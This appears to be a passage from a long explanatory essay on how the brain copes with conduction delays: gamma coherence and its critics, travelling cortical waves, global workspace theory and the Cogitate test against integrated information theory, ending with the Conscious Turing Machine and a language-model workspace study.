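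One detail in the study by Bosman and colleagues fits the theory less well. Gamma at the relevant V1 site peaked 2–3 Hz higher than at the irrelevant site and 4–6 Hz higher than in V4. Two rhythms that stayed 4–6 Hz apart would slip by a full cycle every 170 to 250 ms, so they could not keep a fixed phase relation. But the frequency bands overlapped, and the coherence lay within the overlap, which suggests that the areas locked together some of the time or in part of the band.

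Coherence is also related to behaviour. Rohenkohl, Bosman and Fries (2018), in *Gamma synchronization between V1 and V4 improves behavioral performance*, had macaques report changes in an attended stimulus and linked their performance to V1–V4 synchrony just before the change. But Chalk, Herrero and colleagues (2010), in *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, found that attention to a stimulus weakened gamma in V1 and made spikes follow it less closely. They suggest that attention reduces inhibition from the surroundings, and that the change in synchrony is a by-product. Fries expects a stronger rhythm in the neurons that represent the attended stimulus, so this result is a problem for his view, although it concerns synchrony within V1, not between V1 and V4.

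### A rhythm whose speed depends on the picture

Supratim Ray and John Maunsell objected that gamma is too unsteady to route signals, because its frequency changes with what the animal sees. In V1, higher contrast produces faster gamma. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* describes similar shifts in recordings from human visual cortex: the highest contrasts raised gamma's frequency, and larger striped patterns lowered it while increasing its power. A single face has bright and dim parts, so the V1 neurons that represent it should oscillate at several frequencies. If two groups differ by 5 Hz, their spikes shift from arriving together to arriving half a cycle apart within 100 ms.

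A varying frequency also makes long paths harder to use, because when the rhythm speeds up, the phase lag they need changes more than it does for short paths. Entrainment could correct the mismatch, but only after the faster spikes have arrived and had time to shift the receiver's rhythm, which may take too long if gamma lasts only briefly. *Distributed and dynamical communication* (2024) points out that gamma looks regular and sustained only when researchers average over many trials.

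Many images produce little gamma. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, a 2024 review, describes human recordings by Dora Hermes and colleagues in which only striped patterns reliably produced a narrow-band gamma rhythm. Faces, houses and noise patterns did so at only a fraction of the electrodes. In *Gamma oscillations in primate primary visual cortex are severely attenuated*, Shirhatti, Ravishankar and Ray (2022) showed monkeys striped patterns with small breaks. The breaks had a modest effect on firing but cut gamma drastically. People have no trouble seeing faces or broken lines, so gamma cannot be the only way visual signals get from one area to another, though it could still help select among those signals.

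In *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, Akam and Kullmann (2012) asked whether selecting a signal this way would work even with a steady rhythm. They modelled a receiver that has to pick out a target signal among distractors, and whose sensitivity rises and falls in time with the target. It succeeds only if the target's rhythm differs from the distractors' in strength, phase or frequency. Distractors that oscillate in the same frequency band without a fixed phase relation to the target severely reduce accuracy, because they drift in and out of the receiver's sensitive phase.

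In the formula for the transmitted signal, the deepest rhythms let a well-timed target through at a steady 1.5, while a drifting distractor averages 1 but swings between 0.5 and 1.5. A receiver can tell them apart if it averages over a full swing. For the 2–3 Hz difference between Bosman's two V1 sites, one full swing takes 330 to 500 ms, which is longer than the slowest timescale, 250 ms, in the cortical model by Li, Li and Wang. The frequency difference would therefore separate the two stimuli poorly unless attention also made one rhythm stronger or kept the other at an unfavourable phase.

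### Whether coherence causes communication or follows from it

The most damaging criticism is that coherence between areas can be a consequence of communication and not its cause, as Schneider, Broggini and colleagues conclude in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication* (2021). Researchers usually compute coherence from field potentials, which mainly reflect the currents that arriving spikes produce at synapses. Spikes from V1 produce such currents in V4 as well as in V1, so the V4 field contains a delayed copy of V1's rhythm even if no V4 neuron fires rhythmically.

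*Brain rhythms in cognition* (2025), a review of disputes about rhythms, lists what coherence depends on in this model: the strength of the connection, the power spectra of the two areas, and how closely the signal that the sender transmits matches its own field. In a simplified form,

coherence² = c² × w²S ÷ (w²S + N)

where S is the sender's power at a given frequency, N is the receiver's own power at that frequency, w is the strength of the connection and c is the match between the sender's field and its output. Take w = 0.2 and c = 1. If the sender and receiver have equal power, coherence² is 0.04. If a striped pattern then makes the sender's power 25 times as large, coherence² rises to 0.5. The connection has not changed, and the receiver need not have become any more sensitive to its input.

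The copied signal also arrives one conduction delay late, which is the lag that Fries's theory requires. Finding this lag in a recording is therefore not evidence for his theory over Schneider's.

Schneider and colleagues tested the model on gamma between the thalamus and V1 and on beta between parietal and frontal areas, and found that changes in the sender's power accounted for the changes in coherence. They also used light to silence neurons in the receiving area, and concluded that coherence came from the arriving input and did not require the receiver's spikes to follow the rhythm. Bosman's attention experiment is also hard to interpret, because its two V1 sites differed in frequency. In *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023) used simulations to show that the sender's peak frequency largely determines how strong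 the coherence is. A small shift in V1's frequency could therefore make V4 more coherent with the attended site even if coherence plays no part in selecting that site's signals.

Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, distinguish four ways in which areas might coordinate: synchronised rhythms as Fries describes them, resonance, non-linear integration of inputs, and plain linear transmission, which produces coherence as a side effect. In resonance, a receiver responds best to input at its preferred frequency. In the model from *Communication through Resonance in Spiking Neuronal Networks* (Hahn, Bujan and colleagues, 2014), resonance amplifies weak synchronous signals enough to cross weak connections, and coherence emerges without a separate mechanism to align the areas.

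Defenders can point to the firing of V4 neurons, since a copy of V1's rhythm in V4's local field potential would not by itself make those neurons fire in time with it. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports recordings from 311 single neurons in V1 and 397 in V4. Among the neurons that fired in time with V1's gamma rhythm, those in V4 fired on average 1.51 radians (87°) out of phase with those in V1. If V4 trails V1, that is a delay of about 4 ms at 60 Hz. But only some neurons followed the rhythm, and Vinck and colleagues count the differences between cell types and cortical layers among the major challenges to Fries's theory.

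Some theorists think the two sides describe one process. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a model in which neurons divide their response by the activity of their neighbours, which produces a resonance. In the model, communication between V1 and V2 is strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaks, because the same circuit produces both. If the model is right, coherence is a reliable sign of communication, but it may not control it.

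### Stimulating the cortex at different phases

In 2024 *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* noted that definitive causal evidence was still missing. Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025) came much closer to providing it in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*. Two macaques watched a continuously changing shape and had to release a lever when the original shape came back. Two of the stimuli on the screen lay within the receptive field of the recorded V4 neurons. At a random moment, the researchers sent a single weak electrical pulse into V2, an area that projects to V4. The pulse made a small number of V2 neurons fire together, and their spikes reached V4 about 9 ms later, at whatever phase V4's gamma rhythm was in.

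V4 neurons fired extra spikes only if the input arrived within about a quarter of the cycle, near the peak of excitability. The monkeys' performance followed the same pattern. They missed the target in 31.9% of trials when the pulse came at the most disruptive phase, 15% when it came at the least disruptive phase, and 12.5% without a pulse. Their responses were also 45 to 70 ms slower at the disruptive phase. The effect was just as strong when the stimulated V2 neurons represented a distractor, which suggests that the interference happened in V4.

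The phase analysis used only sessions in which pulses had increased the number of misses, 16 of 17 in one monkey and 26 of 40 in the other. This selection inflates the average effect of a pulse, but it should not create a dependence on phase, because the pulses came at random times. The experiment is good evidence for half of Fries's theory, that a receiver's gamma phase controls how much effect an input has. The other half is that the brain uses this control by timing attended signals to arrive at the right phase and distracting ones at the wrong phase. The artificial spikes were not timed this way, and the pulses had no substantial effect on the timing of V4's own rhythm.

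Human studies have not settled this either. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations* used magnetic pulses over a frontal area to imitate attention signals, and its results fit the idea that phase shifts can select signals over short periods. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, tested proposed mechanisms across the whole brain with magnetoencephalography, which measures from outside the head the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. These fields also come mostly from synaptic currents, so correlations between rhythms in these recordings are open to Schneider's objection.

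A decisive experiment would change the phase between two areas while holding their power and firing rates fixed. Researchers could make neurons in V1 and V4 sensitive to light, drive both groups at 60 Hz with constant strength, and vary only the lag between them. If the delay is 5 ms, Fries's theory predicts that V4 will carry the most information about V1's stimulus when V4 trails by 108°, and that the best lag will fall to 72° if the rhythm slows to 40 Hz. If coherence is only a by-product, the lag should make little difference. After the result from Bremen, it would be surprising if the lag had no effect, so the main question is whether the effect is large enough to account for what attention does.

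Even a large peak would show only that the cortex can route signals by phase when an outside source imposes a regular rhythm. To show that it normally does this, the researchers would have to shift V1's natural gamma by half a cycle while an animal attends, again without changing power or firing rate, and find that the animal starts to miss the target or respond to the distractor.

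## The view that travelling waves put delays to use

On the routing theory, the brain has to allow for conduction delays, but another group of researchers thinks it benefits from them. Activity spreading across the cortex reaches each place at a different time, producing a travelling wave, in which the peak of excitability moves over the surface. On this view, the time differences let the cortex hold a brief record of recent input and order its processing, although the places involved never peak at the same instant.

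### How slow axons make a wave

Many cortical neurons have horizontal axons, side branches that run parallel to the surface for up to several millimetres and mostly lack myelin. When a group of neurons fires, its spikes reach nearby neurons before distant ones. At 0.3 m/s, activity takes 10 ms to spread 3 mm and 33 ms to spread 10 mm. If the group fires rhythmically at 10 Hz, the far end of a 10 mm strip is a third of a cycle (120°) behind the near end. At 30 Hz it is a whole cycle behind, so the two ends are in step again and the points between them cover the rest of the cycle.

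Dugué and Chavane (2025), in *Traveling waves across scales*, describe the spread over longer horizontal distances as subthreshold, which means that the arriving spikes change how close distant neurons are to firing but usually don't make them fire. A wave within one area is therefore mostly a moving change in how strongly neurons respond to other input. Such waves can follow a stimulus or arise spontaneously (Muller, Chavane and colleagues, 2018, *Cortical travelling waves*).

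### Waves and faint targets in marmosets

The best-known evidence that these waves affect perception comes from two marmosets. In *Spontaneous travelling cortical waves gate perception in behaving primates* (2020), Davis, Muller and colleagues implanted grids of 64 and 40 electrodes in MT, a visual area that responds to motion. Field potentials showed about 12 spontaneous waves a second in one animal and 9 in the other. The waves travelled at 0.1 to 0.6 m/s, the same range as conduction speeds in unmyelinated horizontal axons.

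The monkeys had to keep their eyes still until a faint pattern appeared for 200 ms in one of two places, and then look at it within half a second. The researchers set the contrast so that each monkey found the target about half the time. Detection depended on the phase of the wave at the electrode recording from neurons that respond to the target's position. The chance of detection differed between the best and worst phases by 33% in one monkey and 35% in the other. When the analysis included trials without a detectable wave, the differences fell to 17% and 19%.

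The phase that best predicted detection came 33 ms before the target in one monkey and 60 ms before it in the other. The researchers used this earlier period to exclude the response to the target from the measurement. Similar phases tend to recur over the next cycle or two, so a wave at the right phase before the target made the site excitable when the target's signal arrived. Neurons there also fired more. The waves did not predict false alarms, which suggests that they made the monkeys more sensitive and not just more inclined to look at that spot.

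These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best moment and phase for each animal from the same trials. The study is also correlational. Detection depended on the excitability of one site, and a local fluctuation that never travelled could in principle have the same effect. However, spatially disorganised fluctuations predicted detection much less well. Travelling could still have a benefit of its own. If excitability rose and fell in step across a whole area, a faint target anywhere in view would be hard to see during the unfavourable phase, whereas a wave short enough to fit inside the area would leave some part of it excitable at any moment.

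### Deriving waves from delays

*Spontaneous traveling waves naturally emerge from horizontal fiber time delays* (Davis, Benigno and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of more than a million neurons on a sheet 6 mm square. The network kept itself active without outside input. With random connections and no distance-dependent delays, it showed significant wave patterns about 1% of the time. When connections were made rarer with distance and each spike was delayed as if it travelled at 0.2 m/s, the figure rose to 49%. Local wiring without delays produced patches of activity that did not travel, and delays without local wiring produced no large-scale pattern, so in this model waves need both.

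The waves travelled faster when conduction was faster and were longer when connections were longer. They persisted when the researchers rewired a tenth of the connections at random and varied conduction speeds from 0.1 to 0.6 m/s. They appeared in all 599 settings that gave the irregular, weakly correlated firing of awake cortex. At the peak of a wave a neuron was only about 2% more likely to fire, but a brief input raised firing to 3.1 times its spontaneous level at the excitable phase and 2.1 times at the opposite phase.

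Wave speeds peaked at about 0.2 m/s in both the simulation and the marmosets. Davis's group acknowledges that other networks can produce waves without distance-dependent delays, but in those smaller models large numbers of neurons fire together in each wave, which does not fit the marmoset recordings. The case that delays cause the waves is therefore fairly strong within a single area.

### Waves across the whole cortex

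Larger waves have slower rhythms and are harder to explain. Zhang, Watrous and colleagues (2018), in *Theta and Alpha Oscillations Are Traveling Waves in the Human Neocortex*, analysed recordings from electrodes on the brains of 77 neurosurgical patients, who memorised short lists and then responded to a cue. They found waves in 65 patients, at 2 to 15 Hz, a range that includes theta and alpha rhythms (alpha is about 10 Hz). A typical wave covered a patch about 5 cm across, which it would cross in about 90 ms at the median speed of 0.55 m/s. Waves in the frontal and temporal lobes usually moved from back to front, and their direction was more consistent when patients did the task well.

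*Cortex-wide spatiotemporal motifs of theta oscillations are coupled to freely moving behavior* (Sattler and Wehr, 2025) reports theta waves that covered almost the whole cortex of moving mice. The main one spread outwards from the retrosplenial cortex, a region near the midline, and was larger when the mouse ran faster. In people, scalp electrodes pick up alpha waves that travel mostly forwards during visual stimulation and backwards at rest, according to the studies cited in *A hierarchical multiscale model of forward and backward alpha-band traveling waves*.

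Conduction delays alone cannot easily explain the wave speeds in Zhang's patients, because the myelinated fibres between areas conduct at several metres per second, roughly ten times as fast as the waves. Dugué and Chavane point out that each area also takes time to respond, and that these response times add up along a chain of areas. In the figures they compile, V1 and V2, the next visual area, lie about 9.3 mm apart. Spikes cross that distance in about 1 ms, but V2 responds to a stimulus about 20 ms after V1. Someone who timed only the responses would see a wave moving at about 0.5 m/s (9.3 mm ÷ 20 ms), which is close to Zhang's median, even though the axonal delay makes up only a twentieth of the 20 ms.

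A wave can even appear with no delay at all. Take the two linked oscillators used earlier to explain synchrony, remove the delay, and give them slightly different natural frequencies. If the link is strong enough to lock them together, the faster one stays ahead by a constant phase:

sin(phase lead) = difference in natural frequency ÷ (2 × strength of the link)

Suppose two linked groups have natural frequencies of 8.25 and 7.75 Hz, and the link can shift each group's frequency by up to 1 Hz. The sine of the phase lead is the frequency difference divided by the largest combined shift, 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, so the faster group leads by 14.5°, or 5 ms at the shared frequency of 8 Hz. If the groups are 1 cm apart, activity seems to travel between them at 2 m/s. Doubling the strength of the link halves the lead and doubles the apparent speed to 4 m/s, without changing the axons.

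Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, because the direction of the waves in their patients followed local differences in frequency. Sato (2022), in *Cortical traveling waves reflect state-dependent hierarchical sequencing of local regions*, found something similar in a model based on the human brain's wiring, where regions with a higher natural frequency came earlier in the wave. The pattern of connections also matters. In *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, Sun and Forger simulated 300,000 neurons and found more large-scale waves when the connections were based on anatomical data from mice than when they were purely local or uniform.

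### A record of the recent past

When activity really does spread from a source, distance along the cortex corresponds to time. If the wave keeps its shape,

activity at distance *d* now = activity at the source, *d* ÷ speed ago

When a wave travels at 0.3 m/s, activity 3 mm from the source reflects what happened at the source 10 ms earlier, and a 10 mm strip holds a record of the last 33 ms. Two flashes 20 ms apart produce crests 6 mm apart, so other neurons could use the distance between the crests to measure the time between the flashes, without a clock. Slow conduction is an advantage because at 5 m/s the same strip would hold only 2 ms. The latency ratio here measures how many processing steps the record covers.

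*Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (Salk Institute, 2026) describes a review by Muller, Busch, Davis and Reynolds that extends this idea to prediction and memory. The review proposes that waves in the visual cortex adjust perception from moment to moment, turn recent input into an internal representation, generate short-term predictions, and store and replay sequences of events. Experience changes the connections that carry the waves, so a wave can reflect what usually follows an input as well as the input itself. The marmoset experiment directly supports only the effect on perception.

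Dugué and Chavane propose, more broadly, that waves of every size do the same basic job of putting neural processing in order. This could hold even for waves that come from differences in frequency, since each region would still reach its excitable phase at a set point in the sequence. But such waves would not hold a record of the past, because a region's lag would reflect its own rhythm rather than when a signal left another place. How far the record idea extends beyond single areas therefore depends on what causes the larger waves.

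Heitmann and Ermentrout (2020), in *Direction-selective motion discrimination by traveling waves in visual cortex*, simulated a visual cortex that generates its own waves and found that it could use them to detect motion, provided that competition between neurons suppressed false signals. The network responded strongly when a moving pattern matched a wave's speed and direction. The model has no explicit delays, so it supports the usefulness of waves more than that of slow axons.

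Even if all these proposals are right, waves would explain only part of a mind's unity. Functional unity depends on the content of signals, and a wave that makes neurons 2% more likely to fire can affect which signals get through but carries little detail itself. Waves would mainly let distant parts of the brain work at different moments without losing the order of events.

### Artefacts, by-products and zero lag

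Electrical spread can create false waves, especially at the scalp. If two sources produce 10 Hz rhythms a quarter of a cycle apart, an electrode halfway between them picks up both equally and records a phase midway between theirs. The phase then seems to change smoothly from one source to the other, even if the tissue between them is silent. Recordings inside the skull are less prone to this. In the marmosets, the spikes at an electrode followed the phase of the field at that electrode more closely than the phase at its neighbours, which is hard to explain if the field came from elsewhere. *The alpha rhythm*, a 2026 review, describes human recordings in which gamma activity followed the phase of alpha waves and so travelled with them.

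Averaging across trials can create the appearance of a wave or hide a real one. If activity jumps from one place to another at a slightly different moment on each trial, the average can look like a smooth movement between them. Real waves can be lost in the average because their timing and direction vary. Muller, Reynaud and colleagues (2013), in *Propagating waves structure spatiotemporal activity in visual cortex of the awake monkey*, therefore used a dye that shows changes in neurons' voltage and analysed each trial separately. They found both spontaneous and stimulus-driven waves.

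Waves seem to conflict with the zero-lag synchrony described earlier, since a wave gives distant places different phases. Part of the conflict comes from averaging. Two sites 3 mm apart differ by up to 10 ms when a wave passes at 0.3 m/s, but if waves come from all directions, the lags spread evenly around zero and average to zero. A wave that spreads from a point also reaches all places equally far from that point at the same time. The waves in Sattler and Wehr's mice were symmetrical across the two hemispheres, so matching points on the left and right should have been in step while a wave moved through both. Neither explanation covers sites at unequal distances from a wave's source that fire in step on single trials. A relay or common input is more likely in those cases.

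The most serious doubt is that the waves may be a by-product. The 2021 model suggests that any sheet of neurons with local connections and slow axons will probably produce them, so their existence is not evidence that the brain uses them. A correlation with behaviour is not enough either. *Human Cortical Traveling Waves* (Patten, Rennie and colleagues, 2012) found that alpha waves moving from front to back before a stimulus correlated with how fast people responded, but alertness could affect both.

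### What would show that the brain uses waves

For the brain to use a wave's pattern, some neurons must respond to that pattern and not just to the local excitability it brings. *A Dendritic Mechanism for Decoding Traveling Waves* suggests how output neurons in the motor cortex might do this. Their dendrites, the branches that receive input, would filter surrounding activity and respond to particular waves. The paper describes the proposal as somewhat speculative, but it makes predictions about the fine structure of these cells that anatomists could check.

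Experimenters could also control the waves directly. They could make neurons sensitive to light, use light to start waves on either side of a recording site, and present a faint target when the site is equally excitable whichever way the wave is moving. If only local excitability matters, the wave's direction should not affect what the animal perceives or does.

The idea of a record leads to a more specific prediction. Experimenters could train an animal to judge the interval between two flashes, then use light to create two crests of activity in its visual cortex at the same time. If waves there travel at 0.3 m/s and the brain reads time from position, crests 6 mm apart should seem like flashes 20 ms apart, and crests 9 mm apart like flashes 30 ms apart. If the spacing has no effect on the animal's judgement, its cortex may still contain a record of the recent past, but the animal is not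 using it to judge intervals.

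## The view that unity comes from broadcasting one content at a time

Since travelling waves carry little content themselves, something else must deliver it to whichever part of the brain needs it. Global workspace theory is an account of how that happens. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who published it in 1988, thought of the brain as a collection of specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel, largely independently and unconsciously. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. Baars compared this to a theatre where a large audience sits in the dark watching one lit stage.

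Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed the idea into a theory about neurons, called the global neuronal workspace. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, while assessing an AI system. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons, found throughout the brain but most densely in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. These neurons amplify one representation, keep it active and share it across the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than this process. Their theory therefore accounts for functional unity, but it covers phenomenal unity only if they are right that no further question about experience remains.

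### From parallel processing to broadcast

Suppose a face flashes on a screen while a radio is playing. Visual areas analyse the face and auditory areas analyse the sound, in parallel and without awareness. The results then compete for the workspace. If the face wins, then about 250 ms after the flash, activity suddenly spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other areas, sustains itself, and strengthens the response in the visual areas that first detected the face. This is called ignition. Speech, memory and movement areas now all have the information, so the person can name the face, remember it or press a button. If the face is too faint, the activity it causes stays within specialised visual areas and soon dies away.

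A toy calculation shows why ignition is late and all-or-none. Suppose that activity circulates between visual and frontal areas, and that every return trip doubles the difference between the activity and some threshold:

difference after *n* return trips = starting difference × 2ⁿ

If one crossing takes 20 ms and each return trip doubles the difference from the threshold, seven return trips take 280 ms and multiply that difference by 128. A stimulus that starts 1% above the threshold ends at more than twice the threshold, while one that starts 1% below it fades to nothing. The doubling is an invented figure, and real neurons cannot increase their firing without limit, but any loop that amplifies itself behaves similarly. Dehaene and colleagues cite recordings in which the same stimulus, shown exactly at threshold, produced two distinct kinds of response on different trials, as if the brain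 had tipped one way or the other.

### Why a slow shared channel tolerates delay

With the workspace's 300 ms as the cycle time, a 20 ms crossing gives a latency ratio of about 0.07, and even the 26 ms path from the left to the right frontal lobe gives only 0.09. Distant areas therefore have time to exchange signals repeatedly before the next content takes over. They don't have to fire in step or keep a particular phase relation, because a 20 ms lag matters little for a content that lasts this long, like a sustained rise in firing rate. Fast processing stays local. For example, a patch of visual cortex with a 40 Hz gamma rhythm goes through twelve cycles in 300 ms, and signals between its neurons take less than a millisecond or so.

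The shared channel can also settle the order of events. If a light and a click occur close together, visual areas may register the light first and auditory areas the click, with no common clock to decide between them. But if both read the same series of contents from the workspace, they get the same order, even though each content reaches them at slightly different moments. Some distributed computer systems do something similar by sending all updates through a single queue. The perceived order is then the order in which items entered the workspace, which may differ from the order in which they happened, and this leaves room for the brain to revise a perception after the event.

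Broadcasting one content at a time limits capacity. At 300 ms each, only about three contents can pass through per second. The workspace can also tolerate only so much delay, because ignition depends on round trips. In the toy calculation, a crossing time of 100 ms would stretch the same seven round trips from 280 ms to 1.4 seconds. A larger brain could still have a workspace, but it would become aware of things more slowly unless its loops amplified activity more strongly.

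### Evidence for a bottleneck

If the workspace holds one content at a time, a second must wait or be lost, and both seem to happen. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid stream of letters and look for two targets. They often miss the second if it appears within about half a second of the first, although they can usually see it when they can ignore the first.

When people respond to two signals in quick succession, the response to the later signal is slow. The simplest explanation is a queue:

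extra wait = time the first item occupies the bottleneck − gap between the signals

If the first item takes 300 ms, a second item arriving 100 ms after it waits 200 ms, and one arriving at least 300 ms after it doesn't wait. Dehaene and colleagues put the actual delay at hundreds of milliseconds, and Marti, Sigman and Dehaene argued in 2012 that it has the same cortical source as the attentional blink. Slow responses alone are weak evidence about awareness, though, because someone may notice the second signal immediately and then have to wait before choosing a response. The attentional blink is harder to explain this way, since people answer after the stream has ended and still fail to report the target.

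In masking experiments, researchers flash a word for a few hundredths of a second and follow it with a pattern that makes it invisible. The word can still speed up responses to a related word, so the brain must have processed some of its meaning outside the workspace. But the word is not available for speech or deliberate choice, as the theory predicts for content that is processed locally and not broadcast.

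Recordings in monkeys also fit the idea of ignition. In a 2018 study, Bram van Vugt, Dehaene, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues trained monkeys to report faint visual stimuli. Stimuli the monkeys reported produced strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex, while those they missed produced weaker activity that soon decayed. Signals could fail at several stages on the way from the visual to the frontal cortex. But because the monkeys had to report what they saw, the frontal activity may partly reflect the decision to respond.

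The theory is least clear about how much counts as one content. A person sees the red car and the blue bus in a single experience, so one content must be able to include both. Dehaene and colleagues put human working memory at three or four items, and they borrow Baars's idea of a whole "context" when they discuss how much a workspace can hold. If a street scene can be one content, the theory fits ordinary experience better, but something else, such as synchrony or raised firing rates, must already have matched each colour to its vehicle.

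### A test against integrated information theory

The theory's main rival in recent experiments is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its measure, phi, is roughly how much of this influence would be lost by cutting the network into parts at its weakest point. The theory holds that the conscious part of the brain is the network with the highest phi, which proponents place mainly towards the back of the cortex. On this view, a mind is unified because dividing its network would destroy some of what it does. Broadcasting to the frontal lobes is not necessary.

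Proponents of both theories designed an experiment with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), before the results. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, 102 had magnetoencephalography, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* confirms that each method had its own participants.

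All participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two rare targets. The analysis focused on images irrelevant to the task, to separate awareness from the processes involved in responding. The table lists what each theory predicted and what Ferrante and colleagues found.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace |
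|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex: supported | The prefrontal cortex too: supported for the kind of image, but mostly not for its orientation |
| How does the content last? | Activity at the back for as long as the image is visible: supported in a small share of sites | A burst in the prefrontal cortex at the start and another at the end: only the starting burst appeared |
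| Which areas link up? | Sustained gamma synchrony within the back of the cortex: not found | A brief link between prefrontal and visual areas at 0.3 to 0.5 s: found with one measure but not with the planned one |

The electrodes gave the clearest results. A computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, for about as long as the image lasted. Using prefrontal activity, it reached about 70%, and only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. It could tell whether a face pointed left, right or forwards from activity at the back but not from the prefrontal electrodes. A workspace that broadcasts everything a person is conscious of should contain this information, since people can see which way a face is turned.

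The missing burst at the end of the image is a bigger problem for workspace theory. Its proponents had predicted a second ignition when the image disappeared, because the workspace would have to replace the face with the blank screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern at both start and end. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. A more flexible search identified one prefrontal site, but it responded 0.15 seconds after each change, earlier than the theory predicts.

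Integrated information theory did no better on its own central claim. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the image was shown, and only 8 of 53 face-selective ones did so as expected. Synchrony between those areas and early visual cortex was brief, occurred at 2 to 25 Hz instead of gamma, and mostly reflected the response to the image's appearance. One reason for caution is that the intracranial recordings linking object- and face-selective sites with early visual areas came from only four patients in the follow-up analysis. That analysis measured joint changes in signal strength, which are less sensitive to noise than phase, and found the predicted brief links between visual and prefrontal areas but no sustained links at the back.

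*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to name a winner and that workspace proponents published their own reading of the data. It also points out that poor equipment cannot explain the missing prefrontal response, because the same sites responded strongly when the images appeared and other areas responded when they vanished. A workspace theorist could still argue that the participants had no reason to notice an irrelevant image disappearing, so its disappearance may not have entered the workspace. But this would weaken the prediction that workspace proponents had agreed to. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw that proponents of either theory could also respond by changing their claims about anatomy and keeping the mathematical core. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and colleagues still describe ignition in the prefrontal cortex as a well-established sign of conscious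 access.

Supporters of integrated information theory can say that a program's ability to read out content was never central to their view, as the protocol recognised. They cannot set aside the missing synchrony as easily, because the theory identifies experience with how a network's parts affect one another. They can still argue that phase is hard to measure in signals from large groups of cells, or that the network is sparser than the electrodes could show. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for tests in monkeys and mice, with Tononi and Naccache both among its authors.

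The results matter for the problem of delay because information about the image stopped being detectable in the prefrontal cortex while the image was still on the screen. If the experience of a face lasts as long as the face is shown, the brain does not sustain it through constant, detectable signalling with the frontal lobes. Workspace theorists say that the information is stored silently between updates. Their rivals say that activity at the back of the cortex sustains the experience, over shorter paths with smaller delays.

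### A machine with a tournament inside

The theoretical computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have turned Baars's theatre into a formal model called the Conscious Turing Machine, described in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024). The machine has 2²⁴ processors, about 17 million, and a stage that holds one chunk of information. The processors' chunks compete for the stage in pairs, as in a tennis tournament, with no central executive deciding the outcome. Each winner moves up a level at every tick of the machine's clock. After 24 ticks one chunk reaches the stage, and one tick later every processor receives it.

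A chunk's chance of winning depends on the importance its processor gives it, not on the processor's position. Under one rule with this property, each local winner carries the total importance of its part of the tree up to the next contest, where its chance of winning is proportional to that total. Suppose four chunks have importance 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first chunk beats its neighbour with probability 1/3. It then carries their combined importance of 3 against the other pair's 7, and wins with probability 3/10. Its overall chance is 1/3 × 3/10 = 1/10, which is its share of the total importance.

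Blum and Blum calculate that with a tick of 0.1 seconds, the competition lasts 2.4 seconds, which is too slow for a person. If eight chunks compete at each node instead of two, the tree needs only eight levels and the competition takes 0.8 seconds, which they consider closer to the brain. A new competition starts at every tick, so after the first winner emerges, the stage receives a new chunk every 0.1 seconds. Each chunk is old by the time it arrives, but the chunks arrive in a fixed order.

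The Blums also consider a clock of 64 ticks a second, near the gamma rhythm. At that speed the 24 ticks take 0.375 seconds, in the range of ignition in people. However, each tick would last only 15.6 ms, and the broadcast has to reach every processor within one tick, while a signal takes 26 ms to cross between the frontal lobes. A 0.1 second tick would be long enough. The slowest necessary connection therefore limits how fast a brain's shared clock can run. Individual processors do not have to wait for that clock, since each has its own that runs 100 times faster. Processors can also form direct links that bypass the stage, which is how the Blums explain why someone who has learned to ride a bicycle no longer has to think about it.

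The model makes the functional side of the theory precise, but it does not show that broadcasting produces a single experience. Blum and Blum assume as an axiom that the machine has a unitary experience when all its processors receive a chunk simultaneously. Their conclusion that conscious AI is inevitable depends on this axiom and another about subjective feeling.

### Workspace-like structure in a language model

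The most detailed evidence of something like a workspace in a machine comes from language models, which nobody designed to have one. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied the Claude models, which their employer, Anthropic, develops, to find which of a model's internal states it could put into words.

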